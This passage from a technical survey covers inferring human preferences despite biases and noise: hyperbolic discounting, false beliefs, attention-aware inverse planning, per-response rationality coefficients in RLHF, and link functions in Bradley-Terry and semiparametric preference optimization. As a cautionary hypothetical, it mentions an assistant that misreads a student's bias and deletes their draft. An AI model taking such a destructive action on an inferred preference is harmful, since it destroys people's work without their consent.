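Finally, the learner compares these predictions with what the commuter did and applies Bayes' rule. Say the commuter buys a doughnut on two evenings when the back road is closed, and takes the back road to the salad bar on the one evening when the road is open. The learner starts with equal probabilities for the two utilities and for the three types, and assumes that commuters of every type depart from their predicted path 10% of the time. It then assigns an 86% probability to the commuter preferring salad, although they bought doughnuts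 twice as often. A learner that considers only types who do not discount assigns a 99% probability to the commuter preferring doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues' model inferred a preference for the vegetarian cafe from three walks in much the same way. It computed the posterior by enumerating a grid of parameter values, and the computation this takes grows quickly with the number of parameters. With five parameters and ten values for each, the model would have to simulate 100,000 people.

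The learner can separate the decision process from the utility because the family of possible decision processes is so small. It covers people who pursue what they want, if imperfectly, and excludes people who ignore their utility or pursue its opposite. The designers made this assumption before the learner observed any walks.

### Combinations that the walks leave open

Even this small family contains different people who behave alike. With $k=1$ and a doughnut worth 6, a sophisticated commuter takes the back road only if salad is worth between 10.5 and 18. Below that range they settle for the doughnut, and above it they can walk past the shop without giving in. With $k=2$ the range is 11 to 30. Someone who likes salad moderately can therefore take the same route as someone who loves it but discounts more steeply. Evans and colleagues found this trade-off in their posterior, which was highest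 where the utility of the cafe and the discount rate were in balance. The ambiguity would matter to an assistant choosing between salad and a pizza worth 20, because salad could be worth 12 or 25.

False beliefs add another ambiguity. Beth, a second simulated character, walks to the cafe by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop but passes a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If she did know, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles, so the learner's estimate of that utility depends on its estimate of her beliefs.

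Noise can also explain behavior that results from bias. In the model, either naive planning or a very high level of noise could explain Alice's detour to the further doughnut shop. When Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior, the probability that the character in the three walks preferred the cafe rose above 0.59. The inferred food preference thus depended partly on an assumption about how erratic people are.

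More information about the person helps identify their decision process. Given only one walk, the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, as human readers did, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. Evans and colleagues told 120 other people that the character knew which places were open, and showed them two earlier trips to the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

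Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check against, so these experiments test whether the model agrees with human observers. Agreement somewhat supports the model's assumptions, but people could share a mistaken one. Evans and colleagues made finding another standard to test against a priority for later work.

### Learning what people believe from tasks with a known reward

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have the same shortage of evidence. By a formula in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a problem with ten states and three actions has 321 unknowns in its discount factor, rewards and beliefs, while the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers. A common way to close most of the gap is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities,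 but this assumption rules out the misinformed commuter.

If the reward is already known, behaviour can reveal beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a professional tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, the direction of each serve then shows how the player thinks serve direction affects their chances of winning.

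Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this idea as the first of two stages. They assumed that a person acts almost optimally according to their *internal dynamics* $\hat T$, the transition function that they believe in, which may differ from the real one. The person first performs training tasks whose rewards $R_i$ the experimenter knows. The learner looks for the $\hat T$ that makes the person's actions most probable, where the value of each action in task $i$ must satisfy

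$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The second stage keeps $\hat T$ fixed and infers the unknown reward of a new task.

One training task is not enough to identify $\hat T$, the person's beliefs about what their actions do. If someone wanders on the way to the salad bar, the learner can explain every step by supposing that they think any route leads there. This explanation fails when the tasks have different destinations, because $\hat T$ has to be the same in every task. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $\hat T$ to outcomes that some available action can really produce. This restriction suits a person who confuses the "left" and "down" buttons, but not one who thinks a button will teleport them.

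In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, the estimate of $\hat T$ improved as the number of training tasks grew. Standard IRL, which assumed that the simulated user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the reward from a user with scrambled buttons, but it learned accurate rewards when given the estimated $\hat T$. A method that estimated the reward and the dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, so most of the two-stage method's improvement over chance came from the known rewards.

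Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. The $\hat T$ that best fitted their play was a slower version of the game. An assistant used it to work out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

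This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it described the players' beliefs. A model of a slower game would also fit the behavior of people who understood the physics but could not react in time. Reddy and colleagues note that a person may know the true dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them. They also tested reward inference only on simulated users. The method assumes that beliefs stay constant across tasks, which is most plausible for people with some practice.

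### Unknown patience and unknown attention

A person's patience can also be unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who have different, unknown discount factors but share one reward, which is what makes it possible to separate the discount factors from the reward. With demonstrations from all the experts in its test problems, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found a reward that fitted the demonstrations only when every discount factor was correct. In a toy problem, two experts were too few for this separation, because every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

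People may also plan well but leave things out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who attends to a set of objects $C$ and plans as if nothing else were on the road. The driver picks the set with probability

$$P(C)\;\propto\;\exp\big(V(C)-|C|+H_\lambda(C)\big).$$

Here $V(C)$ is the reward that the resulting plan really earns, $|C|$ is the number of objects, which represents the effort of attending to them, and $H_\lambda$ adds a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice. The learner knows the reward and estimates the bias weights $\lambda$.

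With 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately. The penalty was 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. A weight of −20 is enough to make a driver overlook a cone in their path, but drivers with weights of −20 and −40 are both almost certain to notice a parked car in their path, so they behave identically. In a more realistic simulator with ten recorded road scenes, the method recovered three other biases from 12 minutes of driving by each simulated driver.

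Banerjee and colleagues also gave standard IRL the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discount factor. It still could not reproduce the behavior of a driver who overlooked ice. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes never reached the goal. This failure depends on the limited set of rewards IRL was allowed to fit. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability fits any policy exactly, so a flexible enough reward could have matched how often the driver took each action in each state.

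So far, this method estimates only the mapping. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the reward and the biases together, and to test the method on real drivers.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

A hand-built family of bias models can omit the bias a person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner whose only model of bias is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

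Shah and colleagues therefore replaced the family with a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. In training, the learner can hold the reward fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

They assumed throughout that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone does not rule out the sign-flipped planner and reward, so they tried two further assumptions:

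- The learner knows the reward in some tasks. It trains the network on those, then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.
- The learner knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

They tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Six of these people made no random errors. One was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and when it used the first route, the rewards were known for 7,000 of them. They scored the learner by calculating what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it followed the inferred reward.

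| Learner's planner | Average score, people without noise | Average score, noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal, then fixed | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational, then fixed | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network and rewards trained together from scratch | 3% | 3% |
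| Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safer choice when the learner did not know whether the person was noisy. But for people without noise, it did no better than assuming the person was optimal, and an exact planner that made the same wrong assumption did better than any network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccurate planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. When the person was optimal, the exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%.

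The tasks also left little to gain from learning the person's biases, because the learner mostly had to find the best square on the grid to score well, and many biased people still reached it. For noisy people, the comparison is incomplete because the exact planner did not account for noise. An exact planner with the right amount of noise would be a fairer baseline for the networks, but Shah and colleagues did not report one.

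Accurate prediction of a person's actions is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right. On new grids with the same rewards, the network trained from scratch predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, while the network that started near optimal predicted 64%. Yet the rewards that the first network inferred were almost useless, because it had settled on a wrong combination of decision process and rewards that fitted the behaviour.

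Shah and colleagues say that assuming one planner for similar tasks is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. The 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards are another obstacle because no one is likely to collect that many from one person. Shah and colleagues suggest a compromise between a fixed list of biases and a fully flexible network.

### Changing the rationality coefficient for each response

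Developers of chatbots often have people compare two answers, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Ghosal and colleagues fitted one $\beta$ to each kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give each comparison its own $\beta$. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

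$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(\tau-D)}},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $c$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. Suppose three people make this mistake and one does not, and the judge gives the mistaken choices $D=0.9$ and the correct one $0.1$. With $\beta=1$ for everyone, the best-fitting reward is 1.1 higher for the mistaken answer. With $c=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, the mistaken choices get a $\beta$ of 0.02 and the correct one 0.98, and the best-fitting reward is 3.6 higher for the correct answer.

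This works because one of the four people chose the right answer. A lower $\beta$ gives a choice less weight but never turns it into evidence for the other answer. If all four had made the mistake, the reward model would still have ranked the wrong answer higher.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. Before training on these labels, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger of the two datasets. Training with a fixed $\beta$ reduced this to about 2%, while training with the adjusted $\beta$ raised it to 67.6%. When the labels favoured the biased answer five to one, the adjusted $\beta$ gave 53.5% correct answers.

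The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used a small set of labelled examples to reverse the judge's scores for types of bias that it consistently got backwards. They tuned $c$ and $\tau$ on comparisons whose correct answers they knew.

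Separating mistakes from preferences is easier when logic or statistics supplies a correct answer. A judge can recognize that the common answer to the Linda problem is a mistake, but it cannot tell from a receipt whether someone bought a doughnut as a treat or gave in to temptation. Any verdict on the doughnut would be a normative assumption, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which expressed preferences to discount.

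### A principal who is still learning

The methods described so far treat the person's planner as fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead study a principal who is still finding out what they like, such as the film viewer who has yet to discover thrillers. They analyse two models of how the principal improves, and the learner can recover different things under each.

The first is the no-regret principal. Let $a_t$ be the principal's choice at step $t$, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The principal's total regret after $T$ steps satisfies

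$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(a)-R(a_t)\big)\;\le\;f(T),$$

where $f(T)/T$ approaches zero, so the average loss per step disappears in the long run. To find the best action, the learner can simply assume that whatever the principal did last is best. At each step it then loses what the principal lost one step earlier, plus at most 1 for its first guess, so its total loss is at most $1+f(T)$. If the problem has several states, the learner copies the principal's last action in each state, and the bound becomes $|S|+f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For a commuter with $f(T)=2\sqrt{T}$, the learner loses at most 201 over 10,000 single choices, or about 0.02 per choice.

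However, the learner cannot recover how much the principal likes each option. Suppose the commuter buys salad every evening. They have no regret if salad is worth 1 and doughnuts 0, or if both are worth 1/2. These two reward functions are 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them. More evenings of salad do not help the learner distinguish between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for every method of estimating the reward from a no-regret principal, the learner's total error grows in proportion to $T$ in the worst case.

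In the other model, the principal makes Boltzmann choices based on a current estimate $\hat R_t$ of their own reward. The model assumes that the largest error in $\hat R_t$, summed over $T$ steps, grows more slowly than $T$. The learner can then count how often the principal picks each option and invert the Boltzmann formula to estimate the reward. Early experiments distort the counts, but their share of the counts shrinks over time. If the principal's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner's grows only slightly faster, so the learner's average error approaches zero.

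As with a principal who has finished learning, the learner can infer the sizes of the rewards from the mistakes only if it knows $\beta$. The bound is also weak when the principal rarely picks some option, because a few extra purchases of it then change its estimated reward a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the principal's eventual choice probabilities can be predicted with a guarantee that doesn't have this weakness.

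Both models require the principal to get better at pursuing what they want. A commuter who prefers salad but always gives in to a doughnut four evenings out of five does not satisfy the no-regret condition, because their average loss never shrinks. A commuter who wrongly believes the salad bar has closed and never checks doesn't satisfy it either. A learner that copies each commuter's last choice will keep ordering doughnuts for both.

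## Pairwise preferences when the noise is unknown

In a pairwise comparison, the principal only has to say which of two options is better, which seems to leave less room for error than a walk through town. The Bradley-Terry model still fixes two parts of the feedback mapping in advance. It assumes that people compare the total reward of each option, and that a logistic link function turns the difference into the probability of choosing one over the other. People may compare something other than total reward, or their choices may depend on the difference in another way.

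### What people compare

Suppose the commuter has the reward function $R_{\text{eat}}$ and a discount factor of 0.9, and watches two one-step clips filmed outside the doughnut shop. In one clip they buy a doughnut, which gives a reward of 7. In the other they walk on towards the salad bar, and the clip ends before any reward arrives. If the commuter compares summed reward, the doughnut clip scores 7 and the walking clip 0, so with $\beta=1$ they choose the doughnut clip 99.9% of the time. If they judge the decisions instead, the walking clip is better, because walking on is worth 8.1, which is 1.1 more than buying the doughnut. They choose the walking clip 75% of the time.

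Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, the total value that the actions in a clip $\sigma$ give up:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

One experiment compared two models of people's preferences between clips of a delivery van crossing a grid, one based on regret and the other on summed reward. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew the reward. Across 1,812 answers from 50 people, the log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model describes the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. With enough answers, both models led to near-optimal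 driving.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes do not. The proof assumes that people can recognise an optimal action when they see one. For example, suppose a gamble pays either $r$ or −10 with equal chance, and a safe option pays 0. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher summed reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether $r$ is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether $r$ is above 10, which it must be for the gamble to be worth taking. Someone who compares regret rejects the gamble at $r=9$ even in a clip where it wins.

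Most software assumes that people compare summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people compare regret instead, the software learns the *optimal advantage* of each action, $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, and treats it as a reward. The commuter's advantages are 0 for walking on, −1.1 for the doughnut and −2.1 for going home. An assistant that maximises these advantages still chooses correctly, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one.

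The mistake leads to bad choices if the assistant has to plan differently. With a discount factor of 0.8, the doughnut is the better choice under $R_{\text{eat}}$, but salad scores higher under the learned numbers at any discount factor. Estimation errors can also lead to bad choices. Adding 0.5 to the reward for every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, but an assistant with that reward could do best by walking in circles for ever.

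Designers can also influence which quantity people compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to do this: showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip, training them to judge by one of these quantities, and rewording the question. Showing the numbers brought answers close to the intended model, but it requires knowing the reward already, so it only proves that the idea can work. Training also brought answers close to the intended model, but when trained people moved to a new task, their answers no longer fitted one of the two models. Rewording had a clear effect only for some models and settings. Regret's advantage in the delivery experiment may therefore depend partly on how the researchers taught the task and asked the question.

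Regret and summed reward give the same comparison between two complete answers to the same prompt, because both answers start in the same place and run to the end. In that setting, which is the usual one for chatbots, only the link function remains unknown.

### When most choices favour the worse option

Economists often model noisy choice with *random utility*. Each time a person compares two options, they act on the true difference in utility plus noise that averages zero. Under this model, the option they choose more often is not necessarily the one they prefer.

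Suppose that on 70% of evenings a doughnut feels better than salad by 1, and on the other 30% it feels worse by 4. The commuter buys doughnuts 70% of the time. The average advantage of the doughnut is

$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-4)=-0.5,$$

so by this measure the commuter prefers salad. A Bradley-Terry learner with $\beta=1$ infers that doughnuts are better by 0.85, and further purchases only make it more certain.

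If these feelings reflect how good each meal is that evening, ten evenings of doughnuts give the commuter 5 points less than ten evenings of salad. Defining utility by the median feeling instead would make doughnuts the preferred food, but it would also change what the learner is trying to find out. The learner cannot tell from the purchases which definition is right.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that lopsided noise of this kind can reverse the apparent preference, and that it arises naturally in some models economists use. They say it is well known, but rarely stated, that choices reveal nothing about preferences without an assumption about the noise. Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes.

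The usual remedy is to assume symmetric noise, meaning that an overestimate of any size is as likely as an underestimate of the same size. Under this assumption, the option that wins more often has the higher average utility. Symmetry rules out the doughnut example, where the noise is +1.5 on most evenings and −3.5 on the rest.

### What a shared link function adds

If the noise is symmetric, the learner can infer which option the principal prefers in each compared pair, but it can infer little about pairs that nobody has compared. To infer those preferences, the learner needs the noise to follow the same distribution in every pair, so that one link function applies to all of them.

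Suppose people choose $a$ over $b$ 73.1% of the time, and $b$ over $c$ 73.1% of the time. The conclusions we can draw about $a$ and $c$ depend on what we assume about the noise.

| Assumption about the noise | How often people choose $a$ over $c$ |
|---|---|
| None | Any rate is possible |
| Symmetric, but may differ between pairs | More than 50% |
| One increasing link function, shape unknown | More than 73.1% |
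| Logistic link | 88.1% |
| Probit link (normally distributed noise) | 89.1% |
| Linear link | 96.2% |

Under the logistic link, a preference rate of 73.1% corresponds to a utility gap of 1, so the gap between $a$ and $c$ is 2 and the predicted rate is 88.1%. Under the probit link, each gap is 0.616 standard deviations, so the gap between $a$ and $c$ is 1.232 and the predicted rate is 89.1%. A linear link adds 23.1 percentage points to 50% for each step, so the predicted rate is 96.2%.

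Telling the logistic and probit links apart takes many answers. Suppose the learner collects equal numbers of independent answers on all three pairs and tests the logistic prediction at the 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance of rejecting that prediction when the probit link is true, the learner needs about 16,000 answers per pair, or 48,000 in all. Even if it knew the two rates of 73.1% exactly, it would need about 7,700 answers on $a$ and $c$. If the true link is linear instead, about 230 answers per pair are enough.

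No one can give thousands of independent answers to the same question, so in practice the learner would have to pool answers from many people, whose utilities and link functions may differ.

The difference between the logistic and probit links may be harmless here because they agree on the order of the options. A larger error in the link can reverse that order. Suppose people also choose a fourth option, $d$, over $c$ 95% of the time, and that no one has compared $a$ with either $c$ or $d$. The logistic and probit links rank $d$ above $a$, because under them $a$ would beat $c$ less than 95% of the time, while the linear link ranks $a$ above $d$. A logistic model fits all three observed rates perfectly even if the true link is linear, so detecting the error would take more data, such as a direct comparison of $a$ and $d$.

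### How economists dropped the link function

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, usually for utilities that are a weighted sum of observed features, such as price and travel time. Charles Manski's 1975 *maximum score* method assumes only that the noise in each pair has a median of zero, so the noise can otherwise have any shape and can be larger for some pairs than for others. The method selects the weights that give the chosen option the higher utility in as many observed choices as possible.

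Maximum score is robust because it uses little of the information in the choices, but this also makes it learn slowly. Its error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. A more basic problem with flexible utilities is that maximum score cannot distinguish two utilities that rank the options in the same order. For example, doubling the utility gap between salad and a doughnut, while leaving the gap between a doughnut and going home unchanged, does not change which option is better in any pair.

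A *single-index model* makes the stronger assumption that a pair's features affect the choice only through one number, the index, and that the same unknown increasing curve turns the index into a probability for every pair. Stephen Cosslett showed in 1983 how to estimate the curve and the weights together. Later methods reached an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes only four times as much data.

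The choices still have to cover the right situations. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, with an example that can be adapted to food prices. Suppose the commuter's taste for doughnuts over salad is worth between \$0 and \$1, the noise never exceeds \$1, and one food is always at least \$2 cheaper than the other. The commuter then buys the cheaper food every time, so their purchases never reveal the size of the taste. The purchases would reveal it if the price difference varied continuously from strongly favouring one food to strongly favouring the other. Song and colleagues require one *special regressor*, a continuous feature like this price difference that varies widely enough to outweigh taste and noise combined. They also assume that the noise is symmetric and independent of the features.

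### From an unknown link to a policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies the single-index idea to training chatbots. The aim is a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, that earns as much reward as possible without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the chatbot before this training. If KL divergence measures the distance, and $\kappa$ is the most that the designers allow, the best policy has the form

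$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta},$$

where the number $\eta$ makes the divergence come out at exactly $\kappa$.

Taking logarithms turns this around and expresses the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of an answer is $\eta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, so the difference in reward is $\eta$ times

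$$t(x,y_0,y_1)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}.$$

The probability that people prefer $y_1$ is then $\Psi(t)$ for some increasing curve $\Psi$. This is a single-index model whose index comes from the policy itself. Since $\Psi$ is unknown, it can absorb $\eta$. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common training method, uses the same index but assumes that $\Psi$ is logistic.

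The learner does not need to know the absolute scale of the reward, because it can choose the scale that meets the limit on divergence. Suppose a chatbot suggests one of three dinners, and the reference policy suggests each equally often. The best policy within a divergence of 0.2 suggests them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A learner that doubled every index would suggest them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, at a divergence of 0.5. Scaling all the indices down until the divergence is 0.2 restores the right policy. But if the learner doubled the gap between the first two indices and left the gap between the last two unchanged, no rescaling would correct the policy. A wrong link function can cause this kind of error.

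### Why a chain of comparisons works as a ruler

When the curve is unknown, the answers seem to determine only the order of the indices, because cubing every index and adjusting the curve to compensate would leave all the predictions unchanged. Kallus therefore needs a condition under which any two indices that fit the same answers differ only in scale.

Chains of answers can supply it. If people choose $a$ over $b$ as often as $b$ over $c$, then the two gaps are equal under any shared link, and the gap between $a$ and $c$ is exactly twice as large. Cubing breaks this relation, because two gaps of 1 would have to add up to 8. More generally, a distortion $m$ of the index is consistent only if

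$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v),$$

and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are multiplications by a positive constant.

Kallus proves that the condition holds if the data contain enough triples of answers to the same prompt, with one gap of any size in the model's range and another that is small. If each prompt had only two possible answers, there would be no chains, and the cubed index could fit the data just as well. The proof also requires the same curve for every prompt, because the learner combines many prompts to build the utility scale.

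### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus's three estimators all search for a policy without first training a reward model. They differ in how they handle the unknown curve.

For each candidate policy, *Profiled SPO* (PSPO) computes the index of every pair, sorts the pairs by index and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed preferences most probable. For example, if the second answer lost, won, lost and won in four sorted pairs, its fitted probabilities of winning are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. PSPO then chooses the policy whose curve fits best. Kallus proves that PSPO finds the right policy with unlimited data, but does not show how much data it needs for a given accuracy. Small changes to the policy can reorder the pairs and change the fit abruptly, which makes it hard to search for the best policy.

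For each candidate policy, *Orthogonalized SPO* (OSPO) estimates the curve by local averaging, measuring how often the second answer won among pairs with similar indices. The method is designed so that small errors in the curve affect the learned policy by roughly their square. A 10% error would contribute on the order of 1%. An index and its negative fit equally well because the fitted curve may slope either way. A learner that picked the wrong one would favour the worst answers, so it has to check afterwards that a higher index goes with more wins.

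*Ranking SPO* (RSPO) avoids estimating the curve. It compares pairs with each other to find a policy that gives a higher index to pairs in which the second answer won than to pairs in which it lost. RSPO therefore uses differences between large and small indices, while maximum score depends only on whether each index is on the right side of zero.

RSPO's guarantees can be much weaker than OSPO's. For one flexible class of policies, Kallus's bound on the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO. Both bounds are upper limits, so the real errors may shrink faster.

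All the guarantees assume that the set of policies considered contains the best one and that training finds the exact optimum of each objective. Neither assumption is certain to hold for a neural network. If the best policy is outside the set, each estimator approaches its own closest fit, which may not be the available policy with the most reward. The practical version of RSPO also replaces its yes-or-no ranking score with a smooth logistic loss, so its main theorem does not apply directly.

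### Tests with a known reward

Kallus tested the methods on simulated answers, varying the link while keeping the reward fixed. The link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by $s$ and the other right by $s$. At $s=0$ it is an ordinary logistic curve. At $s=1.5$ it is nearly flat in the middle, and simulated respondents choose the better option 51% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5, 56% when it is 1 and 94% when it is 2.

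In the first test, each method learned from 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions, and Kallus repeated this 1,000 times. All the methods did well at $s=0$. As $s$ grew, DPO and RSPO earned less reward, although RSPO did better than DPO under small shifts. OSPO did best throughout, and PSPO earned less than OSPO but was hardly affected by the shift.

The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them in place of a person. Kallus turned the difference in scores into simulated preferences with the same family of links. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve, and the three new methods declined less. This time RSPO was the most stable of the three, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results.

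The second test had only four repetitions, so it gives little evidence about which method is best for language models. Both tests support the claims that a badly wrong link can harm training and that estimating the link can help. Neither test used human answers, so they do not establish how wrong the logistic link is for people. If human answers followed a probit link, the benefit of estimating the link would probably be much smaller than at $s=1.5$.

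### Improving a policy from signs alone

A learner can also improve a policy without estimating any utility gaps. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, propose a method that repeats four steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and new policies, and ask which results are better.
3. Repeat the question $N$ times and take a majority vote.
4. Move in the random direction if the new policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

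A move in a random direction is unlikely to be the best one, but it usually improves the policy if the votes are right. The calculation doesn't use the size of the preference. Zhang and Ying assume only that the link function is smooth and increasing, has a positive slope at zero, and treats the two options alike, so that equal options each win half of the time.

The votes may favor the worse policy, because people judge individual runs and not the policies themselves. Suppose a new policy does better than the old one by 1 on 70% of runs and worse by 4 on the rest. A perfectly reliable judge who compares single runs picks the new policy 70% of the time, although it is worse on average. This is the doughnut problem again, caused here by luck in the runs rather than noise in the judge. If the judge instead compares the average of nine runs of each policy, and the differences between runs are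 independent, the new policy wins only 20% of the time.

Larger batches help with this, but more votes do not. Zhang and Ying prove that with batches of $D$ runs, each with a total reward between 0 and $H$, the judge can distinguish policies whose average rewards differ by more than roughly $H/\sqrt{D}$. They acknowledge that people may be poor at averaging a large batch. Even with reliable votes, they guarantee only that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy overall.

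The experiments tested the method on two simulated robots, with one run per policy and one vote per step. The table gives the average final reward when the simulated judge used a logistic or a linear link. ZPG, an earlier method by the same authors, and DPO assumed a logistic link in both cases.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
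| DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The comparison with ZPG best isolates the effect of the link, because ZPG and Sign-SZPO are otherwise similar. Changing the link lowered ZPG's score by 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, but lowered Sign-SZPO's by only about 50 on each. DPO was far behind even with the right link, so most of its deficit has another cause. Zhang and Ying attribute the success with single runs partly to the robots' movements being mostly predictable, so that chance had little effect.

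Sign-SZPO finds a policy for one task and does not recover the reward, so the learner would need new comparisons if the robot's weight or surroundings changed. Sign-SZPO also needs someone to judge fresh runs throughout training, whereas Kallus's methods work with a fixed set of answers.

### When no utility fits the answers

Replacing the logistic curve does not help if people's answers form a cycle. Suppose they choose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$, each 70% of the time. Under any shared link that treats the options alike, $a$ would have to beat $c$ at least 70% of the time, but here it does so only 30% of the time. This requirement is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains the limitation by counting. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own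 preference rate, but a utility for each option supplies only nine independent numbers. Researchers can test for strong stochastic transitivity before fitting a model.

A Bradley-Terry learner will still return a utility for each option. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the learner finds the utilities whose predicted preference rates have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

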